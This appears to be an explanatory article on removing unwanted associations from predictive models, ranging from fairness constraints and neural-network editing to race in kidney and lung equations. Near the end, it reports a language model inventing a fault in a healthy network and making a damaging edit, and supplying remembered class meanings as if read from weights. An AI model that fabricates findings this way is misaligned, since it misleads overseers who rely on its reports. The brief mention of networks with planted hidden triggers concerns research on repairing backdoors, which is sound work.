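loss = ordinary loss + (λ/n) × Σ (∂ŷ/∂z)².

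Here z is the input that the model should not rely on, ŷ is the prediction, n is the number of training cases and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative ∂ŷ/∂z, called an input gradient, is the rate at which the prediction changes as z changes. If the prediction does not depend on z, the penalty is zero.

The idea comes from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which cites the asthma case as a motivation. In their version, a person can mark different inputs as irrelevant for different cases. They tested it on images of handwritten digits with a gray square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the original images, which had no squares, it had scored 96% on the test. Penalizing reliance on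 the squares overcame the problem.

In another experiment, Ross and colleagues made tiny images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one based on the corners and the other on the top row. Without a penalty, networks always learned the corner rule. When penalized for using the corners, they switched to the top row, and when penalized for using both, they did no better than guessing. A penalty can therefore move a network to the next available rule, which is useful only if that rule is better.

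The input gradient is also an imperfect measure of how much a network relies on a feature. Asthma is either 0 or 1 in the data, and a network's prediction could be flat near both values but change steeply between them. The gradient would then be zero at both values, so the penalty would be zero even though asthma changes the prediction.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) addresses this weakness by penalizing the largest gradient in a region around each training example, in which only the marked inputs vary. If the gradient stays below δ throughout a region of radius ε, moving those inputs from the center to any point in the region can change the prediction by at most δ × ε. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for large networks, so the method approximates it with random sampling, a directed search or an upper bound. Across the paper's experiments,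 the method made about 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods. It worked with markings on only a fifth of the training examples, and the quality of the markings mattered more than their number.

These penalties suit inputs that should have no effect. For asthma, even a perfect penalty would have the same limit as a monotonicity constraint.

### When a fairness constraint recovers the better classifier

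Constraints can also apply to groups. Equal opportunity, for example, requires a classifier to accept the same share of the truly qualified people in each group. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, training on biased data with this constraint produces the classifier that is most accurate on unbiased data, even though the constraint lowers accuracy on the biased data.

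Suppose 1,200 people apply for loans, 900 from group A and 300 from group B. In both groups, the best possible classifier accepts half the applicants, and 20% of its decisions are wrong among those it accepts and among those it rejects. But four out of five good borrowers in group B are missing from the lender's records, at random. The records for group B then look like this:

| Best classifier's decision | Good borrowers in the records | Bad borrowers in the records |
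|---|---|---|
| Accept | 24 | 30 |
| Reject | 6 | 120 |

On these records, the best classifier makes 36 errors in group B, while rejecting everyone in the group results in only 30. Ordinary training therefore produces a model that rejects the whole group.

An equal opportunity constraint prevents the classifier from learning to reject all of group B. The best classifier accepts 80% of the good borrowers in group A. It also accepts 80% of the good borrowers who remain in group B's records (24 of 30), because the missing ones were lost at random. A classifier that rejected all of group B would also have to reject all the good borrowers in group A, which would cause far more errors. The most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraint is therefore the best classifier.

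| Training | Accuracy on the biased records | Accuracy on all 1,200 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | 80.6% | 72.5% |
| With equal opportunity | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Blum and Stangl's general result also allows missing bad borrowers and good borrowers whom someone has wrongly labeled bad. Let r be group B's share of the population and η the best classifier's error rate. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of group B's good and bad borrowers who remain in the data, and ν the share of its remaining good borrowers who carry the wrong label. Equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

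(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

In the example, the two sums are 0.44 and 0.64. If the first condition fails, rejecting everyone looks better on the biased data, and if the second fails, accepting everyone does. Both conditions hold however strong these biases are when group B is at most a quarter of the population and the error rate is below one third. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and extends the result to error rates that vary between individuals.

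Equalized odds, which also requires each group to have the same rate of wrongly accepted people, works when good borrowers are missing from the data but fails when they are mislabeled. Demographic parity, which requires accepting the same share of each group, fails in both of Blum and Stangl's basic cases. Giving extra weight to group B's good borrowers corrects either problem alone but can fail when both occur together.

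The proof assumes unlimited data, bias that affects good borrowers at random, and groups with the same true share of good borrowers. If the best classifier accepted only a quarter of group B, with the same error rate as for group A, it would accept 57% of group B's good borrowers and 80% of group A's, so the constraint would rule it out. The biased records can't show whether the true shares are equal, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere. Blum and Stangl give the example of crimes for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups, although studies suggest the groups offend at similar rates.

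Treatment changes the pneumonia records much as wrong labels would, because some patients who would have died at home are recorded as survivors. But the theorem doesn't apply, because it requires the true risks to be equal, and the doctors thought that asthma patients were at higher risk.

### A constraint or a later edit?

A constrained model can shift the forbidden effect to a proxy. In the earlier example, inhaler use became the proxy when the developer dropped the asthma column. Suppose the developer instead keeps both inputs and trains an additive model in which asthma may not lower the predicted risk. The best fit gives asthma no effect and adjusts the inhaler term to compensate, which produces the same model as dropping the column. A very strong penalty on the asthma input gives the same result.

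This model satisfies the rule, since changing only the asthma entry never lowers a prediction. Yet its predictions average 6.8% for asthma patients and 9.8% for everyone else. Training without the rule and then deleting the asthma term gives both groups an average prediction of 9.3%, because the deletion doesn't change the inhaler term.

Constraining the inhaler too would solve the problem here by giving everyone a prediction of 9.5%, but the developer would have to know that the inhaler is a proxy. Wang and Gupta say the method is completely effective only if someone identifies and constrains all the relevant inputs. If the developer edits the model instead, training may already have split the effect between the two inputs. Editing also requires a model whose terms a person can separate, which rules out large collections of trees and neural networks.

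## How are associations removed from neural networks and language models?

An additive model stores the effect of asthma in a table that a person can overwrite, but a neural network spreads it across many weights. The network passes its inputs through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The asthma input would feed many units in the first layer, which would also respond to age and breathing rate, and later layers would mix these inputs' effects further. Changing one weight can therefore alter many patterns without fully removing any of them.

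Developers can instead train the network towards a different goal, erase information from the numbers that pass between its layers, or calculate a change to many weights at once. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on shortcuts, where cases that break the usual pattern show the right answer, such as a correctly labelled photograph of a duck in a forest. The pneumonia records, however, have no label showing an asthma patient's risk at home.

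### Training for the worst group

The standard test is a set of images called Waterbirds, in which a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The training images show 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The background matches the bird in 95% of them, so the association between the two is faithful to the data, and a network that uses it does well on average.

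Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimized the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimize over θ: max over g of E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, g for one of the four groups, and E_g[ℓ] for the average loss in that group. The training program keeps an importance score for each group. For each image, it multiplies the score of the image's group by e raised to a multiple of the loss, rescales all the scores so that they add to one, and adjusts the weights in proportion to that group's score. Groups with high losses thus gain more influence over training until the network improves on them.

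The new objective worked only when Sagawa and colleagues also kept the network from memorizing its training images, for example with a much stronger penalty on large weights. A large network can memorize these images, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves no high-loss group to prioritize. The table gives accuracy on test images. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the network does worst.

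| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Worst-group, usual penalty | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty, extra allowance for small groups | 93.7% | 90.5% |

The strong penalty made ordinary training far worse for the rare group, because a network that can't memorize every image loses accuracy on the images that affect the average loss least. The allowance in the last row adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a constant the developer chooses. The allowance is larger for small groups because they are easier to memorize, so their training loss understates their error on new images.

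After a wider search for good settings, ordinary training reached 97.0% accuracy on average and 63.7% in the worst group, while worst-group training reached 93.5% and 91.4%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on where people use the network. Among 1,000 new images with the same mix as the training set, the network from worst-group training would make about 65 mistakes instead of 30. Only 12 of the 1,000 images would show a waterbird on land, and it would make three or four fewer mistakes on them. With that mix, worst-group training is worthwhile only if a mistake on the rare group is roughly ten times as bad as any other. It is easier to justify if people will use the network where waterbirds often appear on land.

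### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background to identify waterbirds can still have learned what the birds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain gray. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for an ordinary network, and from 38.4% to 94% even for a network whose training images contained no birds on mismatched backgrounds.

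The last layer of such a network is essentially a logistic regression on features computed by the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the earlier layers and replaced the last one with a new layer trained on a small set of held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. A penalty that pushes small weights to exactly zero helped remove unneeded features from the new layer.

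| Task | Association in the data | Average accuracy, before and after | Worst-group accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 98.1% → 94.2% | 74.9% → 92.9% |
| Blond hair in celebrity photographs | Being a woman | 95.3% → 91.3% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| Whether two sentences contradict each other | Words such as "never" | 82.8% → 82.1% | 65.9% → 74.7% |
| Toxic online comments | Mentions of religion, race, sex or sexuality | 92.1% → 87.2% | 55.6% → 70.1% |

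In every row, the association was real in the training data, and average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. None of the tasks involved decisions about people.

Retraining the last layer can only use what the earlier layers have learned. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder picture below. When the digit predicted the answer perfectly and the lower half showed a car or a truck, the network learned too little about vehicles for retraining to fix the problem. Retraining also doesn't always remove much of an association. A standard image classifier went by shape instead of texture in 21.4% of cases where the two conflicted. A new last layer, trained on pictures stripped of their usual textures, raised this to 34.0% but cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on such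 pictures raised the use of shape to 81.4% and cut accuracy to 60.3%.

A better worst-group score doesn't necessarily mean that a network has stopped using an association. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied the method to photographs of skin lesions, some of which show a patch on the skin. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell sharply. Lowering the threshold for calling a lesion malignant would also catch more cancers and cause more false alarms, so these two figures don't establish that the network stopped using the patch. The Waterbirds result is more convincing because accuracy improved for both kinds of bird on mismatched backgrounds.

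In the invented pneumonia records with inhalers, five of the 100 patients with asthma died, as did 90 of the 900 others. A balanced set would contain at most five patients from each combination of asthma and survival, or 20 in all. Half the patients in it would have died, with or without asthma, so a new last layer trained on this set would learn no link between asthma and death. Inhaler use would no longer predict death either, which is an advantage over dropping the asthma column. But without other useful inputs, the network would predict a 50% risk of death for everyone. Worst-group training would do the same, because 50% keeps the highest group loss as low as possible. Someone would then have to lower the baseline, which would give every patient a predicted risk of 9.5%, the same result as constraining both asthma and the inhaler.

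Later versions are designed to work without group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues describe one that gives extra weight to held-out cases the network gets wrong. It would miss the asthma pattern, because that pattern improves predictions on held-out patients. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) cites the success of last-layer retraining as a reason to make small edits in the last layer.

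### Removing a direction from the representation

The second approach leaves the weights alone and changes the numbers that pass between layers. For any one input, the outputs of a layer form a list of numbers, or vector, h. Suppose a developer wants to remove information about sex. They run the network on examples of men and women, average h for each and subtract one average from the other. Scaling this difference to length 1 gives a direction u. The network then replaces every h with

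h′ = h − (u · h)u,

where u · h is the sum of the products of matching entries. If h is (2, 1) and u is (0.6, 0.8), then u · h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. The averages for men and women are now identical, so no weighted sum of the entries can differ between them on average. Later layers do more than add, however, and may still recover the information from other differences between the two groups.

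A single direction may also carry several meanings. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to rewrite h as a sum of many finer-grained features, only a few of which are active at a time, because a person can more easily tell what such a feature responds to. Their classifier used a small language model's representation of short biographies to tell professors from nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so sex predicted the job perfectly. The researchers traced which features the classifier relied on, read the text that activated each one and switched off those related to gender.

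On biographies where each job had equal numbers of men and women, accuracy rose from about 62% to 88%. Retraining the classifier without those features raised it to 93%, about the same as training on balanced biographies from the start. Unlike developers who train a new last layer, the researchers didn't need balanced data to decide what to remove. But their decision was easy because being a woman clearly doesn't make someone a nurse. It would be harder to separate features that reflect pneumonia itself from those that reflect how doctors responded to it.

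In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models résumés that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex and asked whom to interview. When the prompt included realistic details, such as information about the company and an instruction to be highly selective, the models favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably prevent this.

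The researchers found the directions that represent race and sex inside the open models and neutralized them. The remaining differences in recommendations by race and sex were typically below one percentage point and always below 2.5, and the models largely kept their general ability. This is good evidence that the method reduces bias in a model's recommendations. The study doesn't show what happens when removing a bias makes a model less accurate, because the résumés had no recorded outcomes that the bias could have helped predict. No employer used the edited models, and the study could not measure whether they chose better employees.

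### What equal predictions cost

Where groups do differ in their outcomes, there is a minimum price for removing the difference from a model's predictions. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, derive it for two groups and any model that predicts from information z. Let p₀ and p₁ be the groups' shares of the population, and let Δ be the gap between their average predictions under the best possible model. Let q be the probability of belonging to the second group given z, and R² the share of the variation in group membership that z explains. Removing the gap raises the mean squared error by at least

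p₀p₁Δ² / R².

The gap in any model's average predictions equals the covariance of its predictions with q, divided by p₀p₁, so removing the gap means making the predictions uncorrelated with q. Changing the best model's predictions increases the error by the average squared size of the change. The smallest change that removes the correlation subtracts a multiple of q − p₁, and its average squared size is the formula above, so no method of erasure can add less error. Removing half of the gap adds a quarter as much error as removing all of it, and removing all of it never adds more error than giving everyone the average prediction.

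For the invented pneumonia records, with asthma as the group, p₀p₁ is 0.09, Δ is 5 percentage points and R² is 1. The mean squared error therefore increases by 0.09 × 0.05² = 0.000225, which is roughly a quarter of one percent of the model's error of about 0.086.

Hounzinhin and colleagues studied software that predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly. The groups in their data differ partly because some students know less. Erasing the group's direction from the network's internal state left most of the gap in place, because the network's output also depended on the skill that the next question tested, so the researchers had to correct the output itself. Erasing the gap raised the squared error by 0.021 on average, over 90 times as much as in the asthma example.

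The researchers tested whether a developer could predict how much accuracy the correction would sacrifice. They fitted the correction on one set of students, estimated the accuracy loss on a second and measured it on a third. With data from Eedi, a learning platform, the measured loss fell within the predicted range in all five splits of the data, and the correction also removed the gap for new classes in four of them. On another dataset, with schools the model had never seen, the procedure gave no estimate because the model of group membership was uninformative there.

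Their main objection to erasure is that a model predicting equal success for both groups would overestimate students in the group that is behind. A tutoring program that offers help when predicted success is low would then offer those students less help, and one that ends practice once a student seems to have mastered a skill would stop too early. The predicted gap between the groups matches the data, and the program needs that information. In the researchers' simulated tutor, erasing group information mattered less than the program's goal and how much help it could give. They did not test a tutor with real students.

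For asthma, erasure has the same limit as deleting the asthma term from an additive model. Neither can raise the predicted risk for patients with asthma above that of similar patients without it.

### Rewriting a rule in the weights

The third approach changes the weights themselves. A layer multiplies an incoming vector k by a table of weights W, giving Wk. Suppose a developer wants one particular input, k*, to produce v* instead. They can use

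W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

where C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary inputs and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Putting k* into W′ gives exactly v*. For any other input k, the output changes by the same vector multiplied by k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, which is near zero if k has little in common with k*. The side effects of the edit therefore fall mostly on inputs that resemble the target.

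In *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) used an update of this kind on image classifiers that misjudged vehicles on snowy roads. They made the network treat snow as it treats road, using very few example images. The link between snow and certain objects was probably accurate for the training photographs, since snow does help to identify a snowmobile. Such an edit would be most likely to cause errors on photographs of snowmobiles. The study measured image classification but did not measure any decisions based on it.

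Researchers have since used similar updates to change single facts in language models. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) lists two of the best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, among the established ways to alter a model directly. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods under more realistic conditions, in which the model had to write the whole answer itself. They succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% under the earlier kind of test, which fed the model the correct answer word by word and checked only whether it predicted each next word. The methods failed drastically when used for a thousand edits in a row.

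Replacing a fact is different from removing a harmful pattern, but after either edit, the model should be tested with the kind of input it will receive in use, and on the kind of output it will produce.

### Learned and training-free edits

Some newer methods search for the edit automatically. In *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing*, Malik (2026) started with a classifier that had learned from online comments to associate words such as "black" with toxicity. A second program learned by trial and error how to change the weights in the classifier's last layer to increase its reward. The reward combined the classifier's accuracy on ordinary comments with its accuracy on sentences designed to expose the bias.

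| Version of the classifier | Accuracy on ordinary comments | Accuracy on bias-testing sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.7% | 54.5% |
| After learned additions to the weights | 74.9% | 62.2% |
| After ordinary training on unbiased sentences | 73.7% | 60.6% |

Averaged over 15 repetitions, overriding an association that held in the comments lowered benchmark accuracy by nearly five points and raised accuracy on the bias-testing sentences by almost eight. The edited classifier still got more than a third of those sentences wrong. Conventional training did about as well, given that results varied by two to three points between repetitions. Nobody used the classifier to moderate a real forum.

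In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of language models, without any training, to make the models less likely to write sexist answers on request. They ran each model on 25 questions, once with an instruction to answer in a sexist way and once with an instruction to be fair. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by a weighted difference between its input channel's activity under the two instructions. They then multiplied the 4% of weights with the highest scores by 1 + α. An α of −0.5 halves those weights, −1 sets them to zero, and anything lower reverses their sign.

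Editing five models reduced their average share of sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3%. Instructing the unedited models to be fair reduced it to 30.2%, and combining the two reduced it to 11.9%. The edit's advantage over the instruction alone is small, but an edit is harder to undo than an instruction, which anyone who controls the model's instructions can delete. Results varied widely between models, with the share falling from 15.5% to 3.4% in one but only from 72.4% to 48.3% in another.

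To limit the damage, the researchers considered only edits that kept perplexity below 1.15 times its original value. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss per word or piece of a word, so this limit allows the log loss on ordinary text to rise by up to 0.14. It doesn't show how much the log loss actually rose. The edit also removes obedience to a certain kind of request rather than an association about the world, and the test consisted of 116 written answers, not decisions.

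### Language models as editors

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that a general-purpose language model can read and rewrite another network's weights as if they were text, which they called weight-space programming. According to Nusrat and Nusrat's summary, GPT-6 Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in a network that had failed every attempt to control a simulated car, and this repaired the network. GPT-6 Astra also raised a small language model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of that model's weights.

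New mathematical skill probably explains little of the second result. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) describes the edit as reducing loops in the small model's reasoning. *Edits Without Abilities* reports that follow-up work found the edit equivalent to a known technique, adding a fixed vector to the network's internal activity. It also reports that a standard optimization program found a comparable edit that changes far fewer weights.

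It is important that an editor removing a harmful association understands what it is changing. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested whether a language model could read weights, but not whether it could edit them. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers, each with about 125,000 parameters, but no tools. The model recognized a network trained on a well-known dataset of ten kinds of object, and correctly identified that the four vehicle outputs formed one cluster and the six animal outputs another.

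Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different output positions. The model still found the cluster, but it named the outputs in the order it remembered and misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. It also mistook a nearly perfect classifier of satellite images for one that recognizes animals. It cited one internal feature that responded most strongly to trees as evidence for "frog". These were mostly single runs, and nobody could easily trace that many weights by hand. Still, an editor that supplies meanings from memory could remove the wrong feature and give a plausible reason for removing it.

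*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different test. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 could tell almost perfectly from a small network's weights which game it played. They did no better than guessing when the weights were shuffled, so they were using real information in the weights, though mostly the layout of the first layer.

Nusrat and Nusrat provide the best test of repairing a learned shortcut, because they planted the faults and could check every result. In 12 of their radiotherapy networks, as in the jaw example, one safety rule had never applied by itself during training. Given the weights and the written rules, Opus 5.5 repaired all 12, along with three networks that had learned an outdated spinal cord limit and one of three with a hidden trigger. It changed a median of three of the 433 parameters. In one network, it restored the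 jaw rule by making two units that were almost never active each detect one of the rule's two conditions, and making a third unit respond only when both held.

Fourteen of the 16 repairs made no correct decisions wrong among about 420,000 test requests, and the other two made 2 and 18 wrong. Ordinary retraining on correctly labeled requests repaired every network, including all those with triggers, in about three seconds each, but it made up to 114 correct decisions wrong and changed nearly every parameter. The advantage of the small edits is therefore that a physicist can read them, not that they work better. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion for language models, where such editing "adds legibility, not accuracy".

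The edits could also fail badly. When Opus 5.5 had to give an answer about a network with no fault, it invented a fault, and its edit of two parameters made 2,018 decisions wrong. Some successful repairs used weights as large as 20 million. Every repair with a weight of 100,000 or more failed when the researchers ran the network in 16-bit arithmetic, a less precise format that many systems use for speed. In most of those cases, the network sent every request to automated planning, including those that should have gone to a physicist. The requests were synthetic, so no patients were affected.

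## What happened when medicine took race out of its risk equations?

The largest real-world test of deliberately making models less accurate involves race. Many medical equations once used a patient's race as an input because it improved their fit to the data. In recent years, medical organizations have removed it from several, including those doctors use to diagnose kidney and lung disease. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the American health policy research group KFF, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools. The change remains contested because it can make predictions worse, sometimes for the patients it is meant to help.

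### What the race term did in the kidney equation

Doctors describe kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the milliliters of fluid the kidneys filter per minute, scaled to a standard body size. People in their twenties average about 116. To measure GFR directly, doctors have to give the patient a tracer and time how fast the kidneys clear it, so they usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

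In 2009, a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published an equation based on creatinine, age, sex and race. For a man whose creatinine level S is above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, it is

GFR = 141 × (S/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if he is Black.

For two 50-year-old men with a creatinine level of 3.6, the equation gives a GFR of 18.5 if the man is not Black and 21.4 if he is. American patients who are not yet on dialysis gain priority on the kidney waiting list only when their GFR is below 20, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. The man who is not Black would therefore qualify, while the Black man would have to wait until his kidneys got worse.

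The multiplier was in the equation because it fitted the data. In *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that the association held among 1,248 adults with chronic kidney disease whose GFR had also been measured directly. At the same age, sex and measured GFR, Black participants had 10.7% more creatinine in their blood than others. An equation without race underestimated Black participants' GFR by a median of 4.0, compared with 1.1 for an equation that included it.

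The cause of the racial difference in creatinine is still unclear. *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility* (Robinson, 2024) reports that patients have filed at least ten lawsuits over the old equation, alleging that it rested on a false assumption that Black people have more muscle. Hsu and colleagues did find average differences in body composition, but adjusting for these and for other known influences on creatinine reduced the effect of race only from 12.8% to 8.7%. Replacing race with genetic ancestry gave nearly identical estimates, but the two were so closely related in this group that the result doesn't show that the cause is genetic.

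The pattern may not hold everywhere. In an English study, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, removing the multiplier did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black participants.

### The race-free kidney equation

In 2021, CKD-EPI refitted its equation without race. For the same men it is

GFR = 142 × (S/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age,

which gives both of them 19.7. The table shows how the old and new equations performed on 4,050 people with a measured GFR, 579 of whom were Black. The figures appear in NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, a page from the US government's kidney institute. Cystatin C is a protein that the kidneys also clear from the blood.

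| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others | Within 30% of measured GFR, Black participants | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Creatinine, without race (2021) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, with race (2012) | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 88.6% | 92.4% |
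| Creatinine and cystatin C, without race (2021) | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% | 90.8% |

With creatinine alone, the typical error for Black participants stayed about the same size but changed direction. For everyone else it grew from 0.5 to 3.9, and the gap between the two groups' errors more than doubled. The new equation came within 30% of the measured value slightly more often for Black participants, though the difference could be due to chance.

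The old equation's overestimate for Black participants is also uncertain, because the studies measured GFR in different ways. When CKD-EPI adjusted for these differences, the old equation was accurate on average for Black participants and underestimated GFR for the others. The gap in error between the groups did not change.

Before 2021, some hospitals had simply deleted the 1.159 multiplier and kept the rest of the equation. Black patients then got the result the equation gave everyone else, which was on average 7.1 too low for them. Deleting a term from a centred additive model, by contrast, moves both groups toward the average. Refitting the equation shares the error between the groups. The split depends on who was in the data used for fitting, and about a third of those people were Black.

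Researchers can measure GFR, and the race-free creatinine equation matches those measurements somewhat less well. The argument for the asthma edit therefore doesn't apply here, because it relied on the pneumonia records lacking the outcome the hospital needed to know. The case for the race-free equation depends on other considerations, such as the consequences of each kind of error and whether race belongs in a biological formula. NIDDK says that race does not reliably account for genetic diversity, and considers the added error acceptable for routine decisions.

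Measuring cystatin C avoids much of the problem. Hsu and colleagues found no association between race and cystatin C at a given GFR. Among Black participants, an equation using cystatin C without race came within 10% of the measured GFR 41% of the time, compared with 42% for creatinine with race and 31% for creatinine without race. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled earlier tests of equations that combine cystatin C and creatinine. It found the same average error for Black and non-Black participants, but the confidence interval for Black participants was wide. NIDDK supports using both blood tests when possible, especially when a result is near a threshold for a decision.

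### Who was reclassified

CKD-EPI projected that its new creatinine equation would raise the estimated number of Black American adults with chronic kidney disease from 4.56 million to 5.18 million and lower the number among other adults from 25.17 million to 22.02 million. A Black patient may get an earlier diagnosis, but may also miss out on a drug that doctors avoid when GFR is low. Other patients risk a missed diagnosis and drugs that are unsafe for their kidneys.

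Health systems have adopted the equation unevenly, according to *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026). In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organizations were still calling for a nationwide move to race-free estimates in medication decisions.

### Giving back lost waiting time

Changing the equation didn't restore the years some patients had already lost on the waiting list, so in December 2022 the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system, voted to make hospitals correct past records. According to HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, a US government page, hospitals have had to check their lists since January 5, 2023 for Black candidates whom the old calculation put at a disadvantage and backdate their waiting times.

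By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received corrections, gaining a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years, according to HealthDay (2026). The article summarizes a study in which Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the rule took effect among 181,314 kidney transplant candidates, 31.1% of them Black. The rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, then declined slowly. The rate among other candidates was then declining at the same pace, so the rule probably had little to do with the decline.

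Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving one person up the list can move another down. The study found that the transplant rate among non-Black candidates rose by a statistically insignificant 0.6 per 1,000 listings. If every extra transplant for a Black candidate had meant one fewer for them, their rate would have fallen by about 2.4. The total number of transplants was growing at the time, which may have hidden a small loss.

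Another result makes it more likely that the rule caused the increase. Waiting time affects who gets a kidney from a deceased donor but not who gets one from a living friend or relative. In further analyses described by the medical news site ConsultantLive, transplants from deceased donors increased among Black candidates, while those from living donors did not change significantly.

Many eligible people still received no correction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that fewer than one in three Black candidates had their waiting time corrected, and that 7,484 of those with corrected times had received a kidney by the end of the study. (The 21,119 corrections would cover about 37% of the Black candidates in the analysis, so the two proportions are probably based on different groups.) Some candidates had no diagnosis until their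 kidneys failed, and some hospitals had fewer resources to search old records.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* covers 274 eligible patients at one transplant center. Of these, 109 received a correction, gaining between one month and 21 years. Another 104 could not be helped because the center lacked the necessary laboratory results. Of the rest, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died.

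### What counts as normal lungs

In a common lung test, a person breathes out as hard as possible into a machine that records the volume exhaled in the first second, called FEV1. A doctor compares this with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Until recently, the expected value also depended on race.

*Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* applied different groups' equations to the same American survey participants. For Black participants, the expected FEV1 averaged 3.5 liters with the equation for White people and 3.0 liters with the equation for Black people. Someone who breathes out 2.6 liters in the first second is therefore at 74% of the expected value with the White equation and 87% with the Black equation. In people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), 80% separates mild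 from moderate disease, so the choice of equation can change the diagnosis.

Race-specific values fitted the data because Black people in the reference samples of supposedly healthy nonsmokers had lower lung volumes on average. With each group's own equation, 9.3% of Black participants and 8.5% of White participants had an abnormally low FEV1. Using the White equation for Black participants raised their figure to 36.9%.

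The rates under race-specific equations may be similar because the average difference in lung volume is harmless. But they would also be similar if many of the "healthy" Black people in the reference samples already had undetected damage, for example from polluted air. In that case, the equations would treat the effects of past harm as normal, much as the pneumonia model treated the effects of past care as low risk. The reference data alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

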